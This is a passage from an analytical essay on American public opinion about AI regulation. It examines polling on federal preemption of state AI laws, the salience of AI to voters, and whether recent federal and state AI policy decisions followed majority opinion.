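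Someone can accept all of this and still want strict safety rules. The Trump administration's own case is more about lightening regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) summarizes the concern in Trump's December 2025 order that some state rules may be too burdensome, ideologically biased or harmful to American leadership in AI.

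TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, has presented the industry's case to voters twice. TechNet (2025) warned that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many with incompatible requirements. That number overstates the problem for companies, because they have to follow only the bills that become law. When Morning Consult surveyed registered voters for TechNet in June 2025, 76% preferred a single national policy after hearing about the options.

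For the second survey, from 22 to 24 November 2025, the pollster asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between one national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 71% chose the national policy. The pollster then presented a series of statements, nearly all favouring national rules, and repeated the question, but support rose only to 75%.

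Neither version let respondents answer "not sure", although up to 22% chose a similar option when TechNet's other questions about AI policy included one. Respondents also could not choose federal rules with state additions, yet 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". So some of the people TechNet counted in favour of a single policy must have expected states to keep a role.

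Polls from organizations with no stake in the dispute also show a preference for federal leadership, though a smaller one. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation, 15% wanted the states to lead and 33% were unsure. Republicans preferred federal leadership by 47% to 15%. In May, Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that Trump voters preferred federal to state regulation by 59% to 24%, and Harris voters by 51% to 27%.

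Voters' answers can change when a poll offers more choices. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

Voters can prefer federal rules and still oppose the moratorium. Someone who most wants strong federal rules, but would rather have state rules than none, would oppose a ten-year ban on state laws if Congress had not passed anything to replace them. Many people seem to think this way. In Common Sense Media's survey, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

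The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which offered three positions, fits this reading. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let states regulate AI at all. Republicans answered similarly, at 47%, 20% and 20%. Opponents of preemption can fairly cite the 70% of all respondents who would let states act now, while supporters can cite the 66% who chose an answer that leaves states no role once Congress has acted.

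That reply matters because the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create some federal rules while limiting what states can do. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the bill, polled the home districts of its two sponsors in May 2026, before they released their draft. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California district opposed efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. In Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district, 63% of 637 likely voters gave the equivalent answer. "Weaken" is the opponents' description of the bill. Its sponsors would call it a national standard, and voters might have answered differently if they had heard that description.

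Demand Progress's November 2025 survey comes closer to the choice in Congress, although that group also opposes preemption. Voters preferred a federal minimum that states could add to over a single standard that states could not add to, by 53% to 34%. Republicans preferred the single standard, by 46% to 38%. When then asked to suppose that the federal standard would require transparency from major AI companies, Republicans favoured letting states add their own rules, by 44% to 40%, even though that requirement might have made a ban on state rules easier to accept. Both Republican leads are small, and the change could partly be chance, but neither side in Congress can safely claim that most Republican voters agree with it.

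## The view that public support is too weak to protect oversight

Sceptics accept that most Americans want AI oversight, but they doubt that politicians suffer politically for ignoring them. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, many people doubt that the government can regulate it well, and neither party has convinced voters that it would handle the issue better. Some, but not all, of the decisions that presidents, Congress and the states have made since January 2025 fit this view.

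### How much AI matters to voters

An issue's salience is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. In October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. Respondents named more than three of these five issues on average, so many of the 35% must have cared more about another issue.

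Far fewer people bring up AI unprompted. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 29% gave an economic answer. AI fell below the 4% cutoff for the published list.

Neither the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which listed ten issues in July, nor Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), which listed eight in February, offered AI as an answer. These polls can't show where AI would have ranked, though its omission suggests that the pollsters didn't expect many people to choose it.

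Congressional staff also did not expect AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staff, only 6% named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. This is some of the better evidence for the sceptics, because legislators respond to the pressure they expect to face, and their staff expected very little over AI.

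It is unclear whether AI has become more important to people's votes, since no pollster appears to have repeated the same question about this. Balara reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, but people can become more worried about AI without giving it more weight when they vote.

Some of AI's importance to voters also has little to do with safety testing. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. A candidate can win those voters by opposing a local data center without mentioning CAISI.

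People who expect public opinion to protect oversight can point to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That question covered only AI, whereas real candidates also have a party and positions on prices, immigration and the war. A smaller group of voters could still matter if it voted on AI alone, as some voters do on guns or abortion, but the published polls don't show how large that group is.

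### Whether people trust the government to regulate AI

In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than the United States to regulate AI effectively.

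On a similar question, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government to regulate AI effectively, a reversal since Biden's presidency. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026 among Democrats, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The most likely explanation is the change of president, because Democrats' distrust of AI companies rose by only six points over the same period.

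Someone who doubts that the government will regulate AI effectively may still want it to try. Many Democrats must hold both views, since 77% of them told Annenberg in early 2026 that the government had done too little. So distrust does not cancel out the majorities for oversight. But it could make a particular office harder to defend, because the voters who most favour regulation may distrust the officials in charge of it at the time.

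People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, about a quarter of voters each chose the technology industry, state governments and Congress. A politician who ends oversight by one of these groups can therefore claim to prefer oversight by another.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025. In the survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". At first, this seems to show that the public trusts nobody, which would be worse for oversight than weak support.

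Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. The survey offered no "not sure" option, and "no oversight necessary" was a separate choice. Their regression supports this reading. For each extra point respondents gave to the importance of American leadership in AI, their odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 26%, and the odds for every other option rose too. People who chose "none" therefore seem to have cared less about the subject, which fits indifference better than distrust. The question asked who should run advanced AI, and someone might want the government to inspect AI systems without wanting it to operate them.

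### Which party voters prefer on AI

Electoral pressure is strongest when voters know which party would give them what they want. In 2026 they gave pollsters conflicting answers.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Which party do you agree with on AI policy? | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| New York Times/Siena, mid-September | Which party do you trust more to handle AI? | 40% | 42% | about 18% |
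| Quinnipiac, late September | Which party would do a better job on AI? | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that the Republican lead on AI in the New York Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error. The lead was still unusual, because Democrats led on every other issue in that poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports, which surveyed likely voters, described the Democrats' advantage on AI as "significant".

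Democrats did about equally well in the Siena and Quinnipiac polls, so nearly all the difference is in the Republican share. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" when respondents volunteered it, and more of its respondents declined to pick a party. Some people who lean Republican out of habit may have named the party in one poll and neither party in the other. Opinion could also have changed between the two polls, since Trump was attacking AI "doomers" online in mid-September. When Pew offered "neither" as an answer, half of adults chose it, so many of the preferences in the other polls are probably weak.

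Republicans who want more oversight seem reluctant to blame Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Forty-two percent thought Trump put innovation first, and 28% thought he prioritized safety. Yet only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI policy, while 40% approved and 42% were unsure. Many of these voters either don't know his policy or don't hold it against him.

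Dissatisfied voters may also spread the blame. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought both Trump's administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). When voters don't favor either party on an issue, both parties have a reason to compete for it, but winning gains a party little if few people base their votes on AI.

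### What governments decided

Since January 2025, policy has sometimes matched majority opinion and sometimes not.

| Decision | Opinion | Did the outcome match? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | 69% had supported the order in late 2023 | No |
| Senate removes the state-law moratorium, July 2025 | 55% to 59% opposed the moratorium | Yes |
| Trump orders action against state AI laws, December 2025 | 52% to 57% opposed a ban on such laws | No |
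| Trump creates voluntary review, June 2026 | 65% preferred required review | Partly |
| California, New York and Illinois pass AI safety laws | Majorities wanted safety rules | Yes, in direction |

The revocation is easy to explain without reference to general public opinion. Trump had promised it for more than a year, it needed only his signature, and he included it in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions. He took little political risk, because the voters he most needed to please were his own, and 43% of Republicans had favoured repeal in July 2024.

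The moratorium's defeat is the best evidence that public opinion can influence policy. In May 2025 the House passed the budget bill that contained it, by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the provision was there. As the proposal became better known, opposition grew. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in late June. Advocacy groups published polls showing that most voters also opposed it.

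But governors and attorneys general had their own reason to object, since the moratorium would have taken power from their states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the day before the vote, which left the provision with no path to passage, and Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 to 1 margin therefore greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption.

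Opinion probably helped by making it safe for Republican officials to oppose their own president's allies. The case that opinion was enough on its own is weaker. In the Institute for Family Studies' polls, opposition to blocking state laws was almost the same in November 2025 as in June. Republican leaders again failed to get preemption through Congress, this time in the defence bill, but Trump signed an order against state laws in December.

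Public opinion had hardly changed, so it cannot explain why Congress and the president acted differently, but the different constraints they faced can. A bill needs majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, which gives many legislators a chance to stop it. A president can sign an executive order without a vote, and Trump could not run for another term. Technology investors and several large AI companies had also lobbied for a single national rule, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, championed one.

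Even so, the order shows some caution about unpopular positions. It called for federal legislation to override state AI laws but told officials not to propose overriding those on child safety. It also relied on weaker means than the moratorium, though probably more because Trump lacked legal authority than because he feared voters.

The June 2026 order on voluntary review moved federal policy towards what most voters wanted. But majorities had favoured testing since at least 2023, so their support alone does not explain the timing of the order. Alarm over AI-enabled cyberattacks explains it better. The review covers cyber capabilities, whereas an administration responding mainly to polls would have had reason to include bioweapons and loss of human control, which also worry voters.

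Trump postponed that order on 21 May and signed it only after officials had cut the early-access period. He worried that it would harm innovation, which is also the AI industry's usual argument against testing. Most voters wanted a stricter rule than either draft contained, so public opinion cannot explain the cut, though it may have helped ensure that Trump signed something. The order's final terms were closer to what developers could easily accept.

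State governments have gone further, although governors have also weakened what legislators proposed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take safety precautions and made them liable for some disasters. AI Policy Institute polls that summer had found majorities of Californians in favour. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Both bills had public support, but SB 53 demanded less, an expert panel that Newsom had convened supported more transparency, and Anthropic, a leading developer, endorsed the bill.

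New York followed a similar course. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Trump's order against state laws, issued days earlier, evidently didn't deter her. Illinois has since passed a safety law as well. In California and New York, majority opinion matches the direction of policy better than the strength of the laws, which depended on what governors and companies would accept.

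### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. In Pew's July survey, 42% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% saw it as a vote for him. Prices and the Iran war also mattered to far more people than AI did. Even if voters weren't thinking about AI policy, the result can still change it, because a Democratic House is likely to demand narrower preemption.

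AI companies and investors spent heavily on political committees on both sides of the oversight debate before the election, though not in equal amounts. Leading the Future, which favours light national rules over separate state ones, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

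Several of Leading the Future's advertisements in the early primaries were about subjects such as immigration and loyalty to Trump. Sceptics could take this as evidence that AI doesn't move votes, but a committee that knew its position on AI was unpopular would also avoid the subject. Either way, a legislator who supports strict AI rules might face damaging attacks about something unrelated, and voters who agree with those rules may never learn why.

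The election results of candidates these committees backed are poor evidence of the money's effect, because committees often support candidates who are likely to win anyway. Committees may also endorse candidates for the views on AI they already hold, instead of changing those views.

### Does policy follow majority opinion?

Political scientists have studied how public opinion affects policy using far more cases than AI policy offers. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about federal policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and organized interest groups. Affluent people and interest groups, especially business groups, had substantial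 influence. Average citizens had almost none once the analysis accounted for the preferences of the other groups.

Critics questioned how much the data could show. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the statistical model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%.

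The dispute is partly about what counts as influence. Gilens and Page accepted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but argued that this is because richer people want them too. State AI laws raise a similar problem. California adopted a popular law that a leading developer had endorsed, so its adoption does not show whether voters or companies mattered more. The choice between voluntary and required review is better evidence, because most voters preferred required review and did not get it, but it is a single case.

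Five decisions are too few to measure how closely AI policy follows public opinion. Two or three of the five matched the majority view, depending on how one counts the June 2026 order. If the decisions were independent, a government that followed the majority 50% of the time would have about a 63% chance of producing two or three matches. The chance would be about 44% for a government that followed it 30% or 70% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with all three rates. The decisions are also not really independent, since the same president made three of them.

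Sceptics have reason to focus on how much attention the public pays to AI oversight. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state policy on 39 issues and found that states followed the majority only about half the time. States did so more often on issues that received more public attention. If the same holds for AI, greater public attention would help oversight more than a few extra points of support in polls.

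Gilens and Page also found that most proposed changes fail, even popular ones. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This makes the moratorium's defeat weaker evidence that public opinion affects policy, because the proposed change would probably have failed anyway. The difficulty of passing laws helps protect state AI rules from Congress, but it also makes it harder to authorize CAISI or require review, and it does not protect executive orders.
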